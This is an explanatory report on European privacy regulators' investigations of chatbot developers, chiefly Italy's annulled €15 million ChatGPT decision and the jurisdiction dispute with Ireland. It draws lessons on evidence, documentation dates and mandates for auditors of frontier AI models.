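# What data protection investigations of chatbots revealed about auditing frontier models

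## The investigations, the companies and the law

Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI from enormous collections of text, much of it about real people. In the European Union, this makes the companies subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people. Independent national privacy authorities, including Italy's Garante and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), enforce the GDPR and agree common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Since February 2023, these authorities have investigated OpenAI, X, Meta, Google, DeepSeek and several makers of "companion" chatbots. The United Kingdom, which kept a near copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has looked into Snap.

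In these cases, outsiders with legal powers asked AI developers where their training data came from, what safeguards they had and when they had introduced them. People who audit frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) for safety want to ask much the same questions, and both groups are hampered because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Auditors can learn from the privacy cases, but the record is patchy. Several cases have produced no published decision, and the Court of Rome has annulled the most detailed decision, which Italy issued against OpenAI on 2 November 2024.

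### How a chatbot is built, and where personal data comes in

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and personal data can come in at every one of them.

Pre-training is the first stage and by far the largest. The developer gathers text, mostly from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training program feeds the model a passage, has it predict the next token and compares the prediction with the real one. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, to make the real token slightly more probable next time. After trillions of tokens, the result is a very large file of numbers. Nobody can look up a person in that file as they would in a card index, but the model can still reproduce some of the passages it was trained on. Researchers call this memorisation, and it is more likely with text that appears many times in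 the training data.

The web pages used in pre-training include news stories, forum posts, staff directories and CVs. Most of the people who appear in them have never had an account with the chatbot company and have no particular reason to think it holds data about them. OpenAI told the Garante that it trained on publicly available internet data, data licensed from third parties, and data from users and trainers (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). Companies that own a social network can also draw on their users' posts.

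After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. To make it do so, the developer fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, many of them written by paid workers, and on people's ratings of its answers. The examples contain personal data if they mention real people. OpenAI stated that it instructed its outside collaborators to keep such data out of the fine-tuning sets.

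Once the chatbot is public, it also collects personal data from its users, who type in their symptoms, their quarrels at work and details about friends and relatives who are not party to the conversation. The company stores these exchanges, may train later models on them and may have people read them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) described how OpenAI pays contractors to go through real chats. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf inside other services, take in even more data. An agent with access to someone's email can read what every correspondent wrote. Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, that several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages and had now committed not to.

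The last stage is the answer. Many companies place an output filter between the model and the user to block certain content, such as a private person's home address. The filter does not change the model's weights. The model can also produce statements about real people that appear in no source, because it generates probable text rather than looking up facts in a table.

A simple request to delete a false claim about a person is hard for a company to carry out. The claim may be in the stored training text, in some diffuse form in the weights, and in the saved chats of anyone who asked about that person. It may also be in none of these places, if the model made it up. Filtering out the person's name would stop the answer from appearing but leave the training text, weights and saved chats unchanged.

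### What the GDPR requires

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. The definition makes no exception for public or false information. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, using, disclosing and erasing data, so it covers both scraping a page with someone's name on it and printing that name in a chatbot's answer.

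Responsibility falls on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. This is not always the company that makes the model. xAI developed Grok, but when the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into the training of Grok on Europeans' public posts, it addressed X's Irish subsidiary, which controlled those posts.

A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six:

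- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a public task
- the legitimate interests of the company or a third party

Developers generally rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training, because they cannot practically ask everyone on the web for consent and have no contract with people who never signed up. In the Garante's proceedings, OpenAI relied on legitimate interests for training and on contract for running the service.

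A company that relies on legitimate interests has to identify a lawful interest, check that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned, with special care where they are children. The record of this reasoning is called a legitimate interests assessment (LIA).

Special category data, which covers health, sexual orientation, religious belief and similar matters, gets stronger protection. A company may use it only under narrow exceptions, of which explicit consent is the most familiar. This distinction decided a recent Belgian case. *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, a press release of 17 November 2026 from Belgium's Autorité de protection des données, explained that a chatbot company could train on ordinary conversations under legitimate interests but needed explicit consent for sensitive ones. The two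 may be hard to separate, given what people tell chatbots.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it begins any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The DPIA must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains after those measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The DPIA is the GDPR's closest equivalent to the risk assessment that a safety auditor would hope to find before a model's release. Belgian inspectors found DPIAs for AI projects that were late or too generic, and legitimate interests assessments (LIAs) that were poorly documented, according to *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*, a summary by the law firm act legal.

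Both documents matter because the accountability principle in Article 5(2) requires a company to comply with the GDPR's basic principles and to be able to prove that it does. A developer that weighed everything carefully but wrote nothing down would struggle to prove its compliance.

Another of those principles is accuracy, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that is wrong, given what they use it for. The law was written with records in mind, which a clerk can correct by changing a field. One of the harder questions in these cases is how the principle applies to a system that generates probable sentences.

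Individuals can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in certain circumstances, have data erased. They can also object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data, and the company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds to continue. Companies normally have a month to respond to any of these requests. People can hardly use these rights if they do not know that a company has their data, so the GDPR also requires companies to tell them.

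### The main cases

The cases began in different ways. Press reports of a data leak set off the ChatGPT investigation. On 20 March 2023 a bug let users see the titles of other people's chats, and ten days later the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It had taken similar action in February 2023 against Replika, a "virtual friend" app from the US company Luka (*AI*, press release, May 2025). In the case of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, the Garante asked for information on 28 January 2025, found the reply "entirely unsatisfactory", and imposed a block on 30 January (*Intelligenza artificiale*, 30 January 2025). The Belgian case started with a complaint.

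Ireland matters most because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. That usually makes its Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead authority for a company's cross-border cases. Much of the DPC's work happens outside formal inquiries, through voluntary talks it calls supervision, in which it tries to influence a product before data processing begins. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how engagement short of an inquiry led Meta to pause its training plans in June 2024. The DPC has been tougher on X. It went to the Irish High Court in August 2024, opened the inquiry into public posts in April 2025, and opened another in February 2026, citing the apparent creation of sexualised images of real people, including children, with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

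In September 2024, the DPC began an inquiry into whether Google had carried out a required DPIA before developing its PaLM 2 model. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023 over the risk assessment for its My AI chatbot. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had revised the assessment.

In the second half of 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the owner of Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Digital Policy Alert dates the case back to November 2024. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* lists the changes that the Garante ordered. In November 2026, X stopped training on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator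 Request* relays Politico's report.

| Authority | Company and product | Opened | Issue | Latest known status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Luka (Replika) | February 2023 | Legal basis, privacy notice, age checks | €5 million fine, under appeal in May 2025; separate inquiry into model training | Garante |
| Italy | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | March 2023 | Legal basis for training, transparency, data breach, age checks | €15 million fine, annulled 18 March 2026 | Cross-Border Data Forum |
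| UK | Snap (My AI) | 2023 | Quality of the risk assessment | Closed May 2024, no penalty | ICO statements |
| Ireland | Meta (Meta AI) | By June 2024 | Training on adults' public posts | Training resumed May 2025 with added safeguards | Cross-Border Data Forum |
| Ireland | X (Grok) | August 2024 | Training on public posts | Court case ended September 2024 after X agreed to suspend the processing permanently | Cross-Border Data Forum |
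| Ireland | Google (PaLM 2) | September 2024 | Whether a DPIA was necessary and done | No decision known | DPC announcement |
| Italy | Character Technologies (Character.AI) | November 2024 | Transparency, late DPIA, protection of minors | €158,000 fine on 3 July 2026; 120 days to report on changes | Multiplayer.it |
| Italy | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Lack of information on data use | Block still in place in March 2026; no outcome of the investigation known | Cross-Border Data Forum |
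| Ireland | X (Grok) | April 2025 | Lawfulness and transparency of training on public posts | No decision known | Data Protection Commission |
| Ireland | X (Grok) | February 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | No decision known | Data Protection Commission |
| Ireland | X (Grok Bot) | Reported November 2026 | Training on third parties' data | X has suspended the practice | EconoTimes |
| Belgium | Unnamed chatbot app | Date not announced | Training on sensitive conversations | Order published 17 November 2026; four months to comply, 30 days to appeal | Autorité de protection des données |

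The table leaves out several investigations that had no visible result. Spain, Poland, France and several German states began investigating ChatGPT in 2023, and by March 2026 none had published a final decision about its launch period. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary describes the annulled OpenAI decision as Europe's only final enforcement action on the launch of generative AI. That count seems slightly too low, since the Replika fine also concerns a chatbot as it was in early 2023.

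### What an auditor can look at

In an audit, someone independent of the people responsible examines whether an organisation's claims are true or its conduct meets a standard. People use the word loosely. Chiara writes that the Garante "audited" OpenAI on 11 April 2024, but then describes the company defending its record and asking for leniency, which sounds much more like a hearing. It helps to ask what the auditor could access, for example when a company claims that it never trains on the chats of users who have opted out.

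An auditor with access to records can read the company's policy, DPIA, contracts and internal instructions, and check when each was written. This takes little effort and is the best way to find out what the company had decided by a given date, but it cannot establish whether the engineers' software followed the policy.

An auditor needs only an account to query the model from outside. The auditor could opt out of training, type an invented and very unusual sentence into several chats, and try months later to make a newer model complete it. Success would be strong evidence that the company had trained on the chats despite the opt-out, but failure would prove little, because the model may have trained on the sentence without memorising it, or an output filter may be hiding it.

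An auditor with inside access can inspect the training data, the weights and the logs, which automatically record what the company's systems did. The auditor can then search the training set for the planted sentence, run the model without its filter, and check whether the company removed the opted-out accounts from the data before training. This evidence is the most direct but takes the most work to obtain, because the datasets are huge and the weights cannot be read like text. The auditor still depends on the company to hand over the right version of everything.

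According to Chiara, the Garante investigated ChatGPT largely through written questions and documents. In April 2023 it asked how the service worked, what OpenAI told people, how it kept children out and what had happened in the breach. That October it sent another request about age verification. For Replika, it also carried out technical assessments, which found the current age checks still deficient. Its later inquiry into Luka covers the underlying model's whole life cycle, including risk assessments, the kinds of data used and any attempt to anonymise them.

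### How a privacy investigation differs from a safety audit

A safety audit, in which outsiders check a developer's claims about a model's dangers and safeguards, has much in common with a data protection investigation. In both, examiners have to reconstruct decisions made before they arrived and work out whether a safeguard changed the model or only its visible answers.

Privacy authorities have legal powers that many safety auditors lack. They can order a company to hand over information, stop it from using data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Many safety auditors work at the developer's invitation, under a contract that settles what they may see and publish. Legal powers do not guarantee cooperation. DeepSeek's owners told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, but the Garante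 could respond with a block. An invited auditor who gets a similar answer can do little except report it, and only if the contract allows that.

The accountability principle puts the burden of proof on the company, so an authority can find a breach because a document is missing. But a safety auditor who finds no evidence for a claim that a model cannot help with a cyberattack has learned only that the claim is unsupported. The model may still be harmless, and the auditor has to test it to find out.

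The harms also differ. A privacy authority protects identifiable people, and it can find that a company broke the law even if nobody lost money or was physically harmed. It usually examines past conduct, such as whether the company had a legal basis when it began processing personal data. Safety auditors worry about the harm a model could do in future to people who appear nowhere in its training data, perhaps when used by someone the developer doesn't know. They would learn very little about that risk from a complete set of DPIAs and LIAs.

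## Establishing who may investigate

A privacy authority needs both the legal power to question a chatbot developer and jurisdiction over the case. OpenAI did not contest the investigative powers of the Garante, Italy's privacy authority. It argued that Ireland had jurisdiction by the time Italy decided the ChatGPT case, and the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on that ground.

### What an authority can demand

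Article 58(1) of the GDPR gives every national authority the same investigative powers. It can:

- order a company to provide any information the authority needs
- carry out a data protection audit
- review the company's privacy certifications
- notify the company of an alleged breach
- obtain access to all the personal data and information it needs for its work
- enter premises and examine equipment, subject to procedural law

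Under its legal powers, a data protection authority could ask for training sets and logs, and probably for the model's weights if it needed them to do its job. The Garante used much less of its power. The annulled decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, cites only the power to obtain information as the basis for the Garante's written requests to OpenAI, and mentions no inspection of the company's servers or datasets.

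### How the EU divides the work

Under Article 55, each authority can act in its own country. If that were the only rule, a chatbot company with users across the EU could face a separate investigation in every member state.

Article 56 makes an exception for cross-border processing, which includes processing that substantially affects people in several countries even if the company has only one EU office. Under this "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment becomes the lead authority, and the company deals with that authority alone. The EDPB says this arrangement is meant to reduce legal uncertainty and fragmentation, according to the National Law Review.

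Under Article 60, the lead authority must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. The EDPB settles disputes that the authorities cannot resolve among themselves. Other authorities can still handle matters that affect only their own countries, and Article 66 allows them to take provisional measures in an emergency.

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can investigate it at the same time. OpenAI was in this position when it released ChatGPT from California on 30 November 2022.

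### The leak of March 2023

At 7.50 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, a user told OpenAI that ChatGPT was malfunctioning. Faulty code had duplicated some traffic and sent it to the wrong users' queues. Besides chat titles, the fault could have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. It affected 1.2% of the paying users who were active during a nine-hour window, including 440 people in Italy.

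Article 33 of the GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a leak to the competent authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI reported its leak to Ireland's DPC on 23 March, with a count of the people affected in each country, but did not incorporate its Irish subsidiary until the next day. The company said it had already been working on the Irish office and had assumed in good faith that the DPC would pass the information on, but the Garante learned of the leak from the press.

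The Garante considered that a company with no EU establishment had to notify every authority whose residents were affected. That looks right for 23 March 2023, when no lead authority existed, although the court never ruled on it. The Garante treated OpenAI's failure to do so as minor because the company had fixed the fault quickly and had told one authority. It fined OpenAI €320,000 for this breach, about 2% of the total fine. Ireland's DPC followed up the report by sending OpenAI questions on 13 April, and it had answers two weeks later.

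### Two authorities, one case

The Garante issued its emergency order on 30 March 2023 and brought formal charges on 26 January 2024. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's DPC formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as OpenAI's establishment in the EU, which made the DPC the lead authority.

The timing makes it somewhat unlikely that OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary to escape Italian regulators. OpenAI incorporated the subsidiary six days before the emergency order. The privacy notice that took effect on 15 February 2024 was dated 15 December 2023, which suggests that OpenAI had planned the change before Italy charged it.

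The Garante accepted that Ireland was now the lead authority, but not that the whole case had to move there. It sent the ongoing breaches to Dublin and kept those that were already complete. Both sides relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which France and Sweden had requested because the GDPR has no rule for a company that sets up or moves its EU establishment during a case.

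The Garante cited the EDPB's statement that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is one act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous one is a series of similar acts. The Garante concluded that the opinion did not cover breaches that had ended before the Irish establishment took effect. It added that a change of lead authority does not undo the competence an earlier authority had when it acted, as the EDPB had written.

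The decision sorted the allegations as follows.

| Allegation against OpenAI | When the breach was complete, according to the Garante | What the Garante did |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis for training before launch | 30 November 2022 | Kept it; part of a joint €9 million fine |
| Too little information for users and non-users | 30 November 2022 | Kept it; part of the same €9 million |
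| No age checks | 30 November 2022 | Kept it; part of the same €9 million |
| Leak not reported to Italy | 23 March 2023 | Kept it; €320,000 |
| Ordered publicity campaign not properly carried out | 15 May 2023 | Kept it; €5.68 million |
| False statements about people in ChatGPT's answers | Still continuing | Sent it to Ireland |
| Whether legitimate interests could justify the training | Still continuing | Sent it to Ireland |

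Some of these dates look forced. A company's failure to tell people about training on their data continues each day they aren't told. When calculating the fine, the Garante itself wrote that the breaches had lasted from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023 and had ended because of its emergency order. Its argument would have been stronger if it had claimed only that these breaches had stopped before February 2024, however long each had lasted.

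The split also gave closely related questions to regulators in different countries. Italy's regulator was to decide whether OpenAI had identified a legal basis in time, and Ireland's was to decide whether the basis it eventually chose was good enough.

### Why the court annulled everything

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the order to run a new publicity campaign. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full €15 million. The Garante later removed the decision from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

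On 18 March 2026, a single judge of the Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) held that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but should have transferred them to Ireland as soon as the DPC became lead authority. By November 2024, the Garante no longer had competence to fine OpenAI for anything in the case.

The court acknowledged that an EDPB opinion is not binding law but treated this one as an authoritative guide. The EDPB had written that when a company creates its first EU establishment, "every pending proceeding" moves to that country's authority, and that competence can switch until there is a final decision. The court read this literally. It reasoned that "mainly" cannot mean "only". The EDPB had simply observed that a change of establishment is more likely during a long breach than a short one.

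This part of the court's reasoning is not very convincing. The EDPB had explained its wording by saying that, for a company's establishment to change, the breach must have been committed "over a certain period of time". The court read that as a remark about likelihood, but it can also be read as an assumption that the breach is still under way when the change happens, which would help the Garante.

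The court's better argument was that an authority needs to know it is competent before it considers the substance of a case. The Garante's rule reverses this order, because applying it requires first working out what the breach was and when it ended. The answers can also be disputed, as the Garante's own dates show, and a case with several breaches could end up divided among authorities.

The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of a breach should govern it. The court considered this irrelevant because the facts had changed but the law had not. It noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland after 15 February 2024, and found that none of the exceptions for local or urgent cases applied. The judgment inconsistently dates the subsidiary's creation, first to March 2023 and later to February 2024, but this doesn't affect the result because both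 dates precede the Garante's decision.

The court accepted OpenAI's first ground and declared the other nine "absorbed", meaning it had no need to consider them. It never examined whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, had informed people properly or should have checked users' ages. The court left each side to pay its own costs because the questions were new.

### Can anyone still rule on the launch?

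*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, argues that the court has opened an enforcement gap. The court explained why Italy had lost the case, but not how Ireland could have gained power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any Irish establishment. If a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment, Ireland may have none over the launch period. In that case, nobody in the EU could penalise OpenAI for its conduct during that period.

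The law firm ADVANT Nctm reads the judgment differently. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), it presumes that the DPC will now take up the allegations, which would mean the case has only moved to another regulator.

The EDPB's opinion partly supports both sides. It ties the lead authority's role to an establishment that is "responsible for" the processing, and a subsidiary that did not exist in 2022 can hardly have been responsible for ChatGPT's launch. But it also provides that a transferred proceeding "will continue" under the new lead authority, and there would be little point in continuing a proceeding about past conduct if that authority could not rule on it. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice of the EU may have to settle this.

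No appeal by the Garante is publicly known. The day after the ruling, the Garante could not yet assess whether to appeal because it had not seen the court's reasons, which appeared on 28 May 2026. A week later, PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, wrote that the Garante might still appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione. There is also no publicly known Irish decision on the material that Italy and the other authorities sent.

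The judgment could also help other companies. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek. It has no EU establishment, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. Under the court's reasoning, if DeepSeek obtained recognition for an EU establishment a month before one authority issued a fine, that authority and all the others would have to stop.

A nominal office in Dublin would not be enough, because the EDPB requires a company to prove that its establishment is real and intended to last. This requirement is meant to discourage companies from choosing a friendly authority. On 13 February 2024, two days before OpenAI received Ireland's recognition, the EDPB added that a company's EU headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it takes the decisions about the processing and can have them carried out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB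 Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*. Neither side in Rome disputed that OpenAI Ireland qualified from 15 February. These checks make it harder to use a sham office, but they do not stop a company from opening a genuine one at a convenient time.

### The case for a single authority

There are still good reasons to have one authority in charge. OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023 and had to answer many data protection authorities within a very short time. The Garante did not accept this as an excuse, but having a dozen teams ask the same small group of engineers slightly different questions is a poor way to investigate.

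The EDPB pointed out that an authority can more easily enforce a decision against a company on its own territory. A final decision is also a clearer cut-off than the end of a breach, which lawyers can dispute for years. Authorities that give up a case keep some influence through their right to object. In an earlier WhatsApp case, such objections led the EDPB to require a substantially higher fine than Ireland had proposed.

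Much of the opposition is about Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The privacy group noyb, quoted by PPC Land, complains that only 0.6% of the fines the DPC has issued against large US technology companies have been collected. Billions of euros in fines are still under appeal, so that figure partly reflects slow courts. Even so, a system with one lead authority depends heavily on how willing and able that authority is to act, and the DPC has yet to issue a public decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

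### A company that denies the law applies

The one-stop shop matters only if the GDPR applies. Before Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, DeepSeek's owners denied that the GDPR applied.

DeepSeek's answer was weak. Under Article 3(2), the GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, even free of charge. OpenAI had tried a milder version of the same defence, arguing that the law began to apply only once Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The Garante replied that the law's application depends on the company's intention to offer the service, not on the public's discovery of it. It inferred that intention because the website was free, easy to use and open to the whole world, and because OpenAI and its lawyers had begun work on the GDPR paperwork by 11 January 2023. The Court of Rome left this question open,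 but on the Garante's reasoning, a chatbot that people in Italy can simply open and use is being offered there.

Even a legally sound order can be hard to enforce against a company with no office, staff or assets in Europe. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, therefore turned to companies that have them. In June 2025 Kamp reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content because the apps transferred users' data to China. Kamp used the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to review such notices, and left Apple and Google to decide whether to remove the apps. Such a report can limit a product's reach without the developer's cooperation, but it yields no evidence about how the developer trained its model.

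### Settling the mandate before collecting evidence

The Garante spent about 19 months on the ChatGPT case and lost all its findings over a question unrelated to ChatGPT. Auditors should therefore settle their mandate and jurisdiction before requesting any documents. They should know which law or contract gives them the right to ask, which company in the group has to answer, and what period the audit covers.

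That would not have been enough in Rome, because the Garante was competent when it started and the problem arose halfway through. The Garante knew about the problem. OpenAI referred to the DPC as its lead authority in its March 2024 written defence and raised its Irish establishment again at the April hearing, more than six months before the decision. The Garante could have handed over the whole file, or asked the EDPB for an opinion as France and Sweden had done in 2019. An auditor should therefore check the mandate again whenever the company restructures, and once more before publishing.

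It also helps to keep the evidence separate from the conclusions. The EDPB wrote that a new lead authority can use the evidence its predecessor gathered, so the DPC may be able to use OpenAI's answers even though the Italian findings are void. Dated copies of every request, reply and attachment would let someone else continue the work.

A safety auditor working under contract faces a milder form of the same risk. A court is unlikely to annul the auditor's report, but a contract with a subsidiary that does not hold the model's weights may give the auditor no right to examine them. The auditor may discover this only after months of interviews, or when the parent company objects to publication. Even public bodies with their own powers, such as the European Commission under the EU's AI Act, can expect a company's lawyers to begin by questioning their authority to investigate.

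## Asking for records and checking their dates

Once an authority has established that it may investigate, it usually starts by writing letters. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) sent OpenAI questions on 4 April and 6 October 2023, and OpenAI took 45 days to answer each letter. The Garante described the answers at length in the decision that the Court of Rome later annulled, so readers can compare them with the documents OpenAI sent and the dates on those documents.

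### What Italy asked

The April letter dealt broadly with the service and the March leak. The October letter returned to age verification and followed up on the earlier answers. Judging by OpenAI's replies, the Garante wanted to know what the company meant by a publicly accessible source, how it limited personal data at each stage of training, and how people could have their data corrected or erased after the company had trained a model on it.

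In its most technical question, the Garante asked whether OpenAI used methods such as entity detection, which picks out names, places and dates in text, to find personal data. It also asked how OpenAI handled that data during training and when the model wrote an answer. OpenAI only referred the Garante to its general description of safeguards, part of which the Garante removed from the published decision.

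This was a good question, but it let OpenAI decide what evidence to offer. With its November reply, the company sent six documents and some screenshots of ChatGPT refusing to give out private information. A screenshot shows that the model refused one request on one occasion. In its account of the two letters, the Garante mentions no request for a sample of the training data, the code of the filters, the model's weights or the edit history of any document. Even the number of Italians affected by the leak came from OpenAI, which had identified them from its own log files.

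Written questions take little effort to send, and the answers commit a company to a position that investigators can compare with its later statements. In a letter of 6 April 2023, OpenAI mentioned both legitimate interests and contract as legal bases. The Garante called this confused and took it as a sign that the company had not thought the matter through. OpenAI later explained that it meant contract for the service and legitimate interests for training. That explanation is reasonable, but the company still had to show when it had made the choice.

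### The questions other authorities sent

German regional authorities sent OpenAI a questionnaire in the same month. Schleswig-Holstein's authority published it after a freedom of information request, according to *Schleswig-Holstein*, a notice from the legal information service DataGuidance. The questions covered storage periods, legal bases, security, children, transfers of data outside the EU and other companies' use of the data. The regional authorities asked them separately about collecting public data, training on it, storing it and handling ChatGPT users' data.

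Marit Hansen, Schleswig-Holstein's data protection commissioner, also asked whether "a data protection impact assessment has been carried out", as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. OpenAI had until 11 June 2023 to reply. It dated its assessment 19 May, so it could truthfully have answered yes by the deadline, even though it had only a draft when the Germans asked. It would be better to request every version that existed on the day ChatGPT launched.

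Rhineland-Palatinate sent OpenAI 79 questions in October, with particular attention to data on race, religion and health, according to IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023), a news item from a privacy professionals' association. Hesse sent OpenAI long lists of questions in both April and October.

The EDPB had set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate this work. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), several authorities had opened investigations under their powers to order information and carry out audits. The taskforce wrote a common questionnaire and published it as an annex to the report. The law firm Philip Lee describes it as five pages of very detailed questions. Its topics include legal basis, transparency, security, retention periods and people's rights. Several authorities sent it to OpenAI,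 according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. A company can answer questions on these topics in writing, without giving anyone access to a dataset or a model.

The taskforce insisted that OpenAI prove its safeguards worked. Its report, as summarised in the law firm William Fry's briefing *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, gives examples of safeguards that include leaving out public social media profiles and deleting or anonymising scraped personal data before and after training. To prove that a deletion filter works, rather than just claim it, a company would need something like a test in which engineers plant a thousand names in a dataset and count how many the filter catches.

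The checklist from BayLDA, the Bavarian data protection authority for the private sector, is closer to what engineers write down. BayLDA expects a developer to document the type of model, its layers, and the number and starting values of its parameters, and to assess which training data is personal. The developer should also list the training in its register of data processing, and check and record whether it needs a DPIA. Engineers need some of this information to build the model, so developers are less likely to produce these records only for a regulator.

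### The dates of OpenAI's assessments

OpenAI gave the Garante two records of its reasoning about training, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a legitimate interests assessment (LIA). The table shows when each appeared and how outsiders know this.

| Date | Days after launch | What happened | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | 0 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Public announcement |
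| 11 January 2023 | 42 | OpenAI and outside lawyers began work on the LIA, as part of the DPIA | OpenAI's written defence of March 2024 |
| 24 February 2023 | 86 | OpenAI completed a first draft | A line in the later DPIA, and OpenAI's own statements |
| 14 March 2023 | 104 | OpenAI's privacy notice mentioned legitimate interests in developing its services | Published notice |
| 30 March 2023 | 120 | The Garante issued its emergency order | The order |
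| 19 May 2023 | 170 | OpenAI supplied the DPIA, dated the same day | Letter registered by the Garante |
| 20 November 2023 | 355 | OpenAI supplied an undated LIA | Letter registered by the Garante |
| 23 April 2024 | 510 | OpenAI stated that it had completed the first LIA draft on 24 February 2023 | OpenAI's letter |

The February date therefore rests on OpenAI's word. The DPIA says "Original draft date: February 24, 2023", but the Garante does not report seeing the draft itself. There is little reason to suspect the company of inventing the date, because it falls after the launch and so didn't help its case.

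### Why the Garante was not persuaded

According to EDPB guidance, a company must choose its legal basis before it starts using personal data and must tell people what that basis is. Under the accountability principle, OpenAI had to prove to the Garante that it had done so.

The DPIA named legitimate interests as the basis for training, but it didn't show that OpenAI had chosen this basis before 30 November 2022. OpenAI supplied the LIA only after an express request, and the document was undated, so it could have been written at any time up to the day the Garante received it. When the Garante brought charges in January 2024, it wrote that nothing in the LIA showed OpenAI had made the choice even before 30 March 2023, the day of the emergency order.

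OpenAI partly answered this in its letter of April 2024, since a draft finished in February would predate the order. But the letter also gave the Garante OpenAI's own date, which was 86 days too late. The Garante rejected the privacy notice of 14 March because it was also late, and because few readers would understand "developing services" to mean training a language model on web pages.

The February draft may also have covered the wrong data, a problem the Garante did not dwell on. In its defence, OpenAI described the draft as recording its legal basis for training on ChatGPT conversations. The larger question was about training on text from the web, including text about people who had never used ChatGPT. A draft written before the launch could have had the same problem, so an auditor has to check what a document covers as well as when it was written.

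The finding was only about proof and timing, since the Garante had left the merits of OpenAI's choice to Ireland.

OpenAI could have argued more forcefully that Article 6 requires a legal basis to apply but does not itself mention writing one down. The Garante addressed this by combining Article 6 with the duty to prove compliance. That seems right to me as a matter of evidence, but it makes the breach mostly one of documentation.

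The other objection concerns when processing began. In its charges, the Garante argued that OpenAI should have chosen a legal basis when it collected the web text. In its decision, it treated processing as starting with the launch, because that was when it considered the GDPR to apply. But OpenAI had already trained the model by then, so the finding makes more sense for the later training on users' chats than for the training on web text.

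### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected a mass-market product. It argued that EU law did not require it to document a legal basis until Europeans began using ChatGPT as a service. To show its openness, it told the Garante that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and notices since 2016, including a technical paper and a model card (a short public description of a model and its limits) for GPT-2 in 2019 and for GPT-3 in 2020. In March 2023 it published a system card for GPT-4, which describes the risks and safeguards of a whole product.

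These publications are better evidence of dates than the DPIA, because outsiders could read them at the time. They support OpenAI's claim that it had been open about training on public web data for years. But OpenAI did not cite any passage in them where it chose one of the GDPR's six legal bases or weighed its interests against those of the people in the data. The Garante also rejected them as a way of informing the public, since ordinary people had no reason to look for research papers. It added that people were especially unlikely to do so if, as OpenAI maintained, the company had been working in a specialised field and had not expected a large audience.

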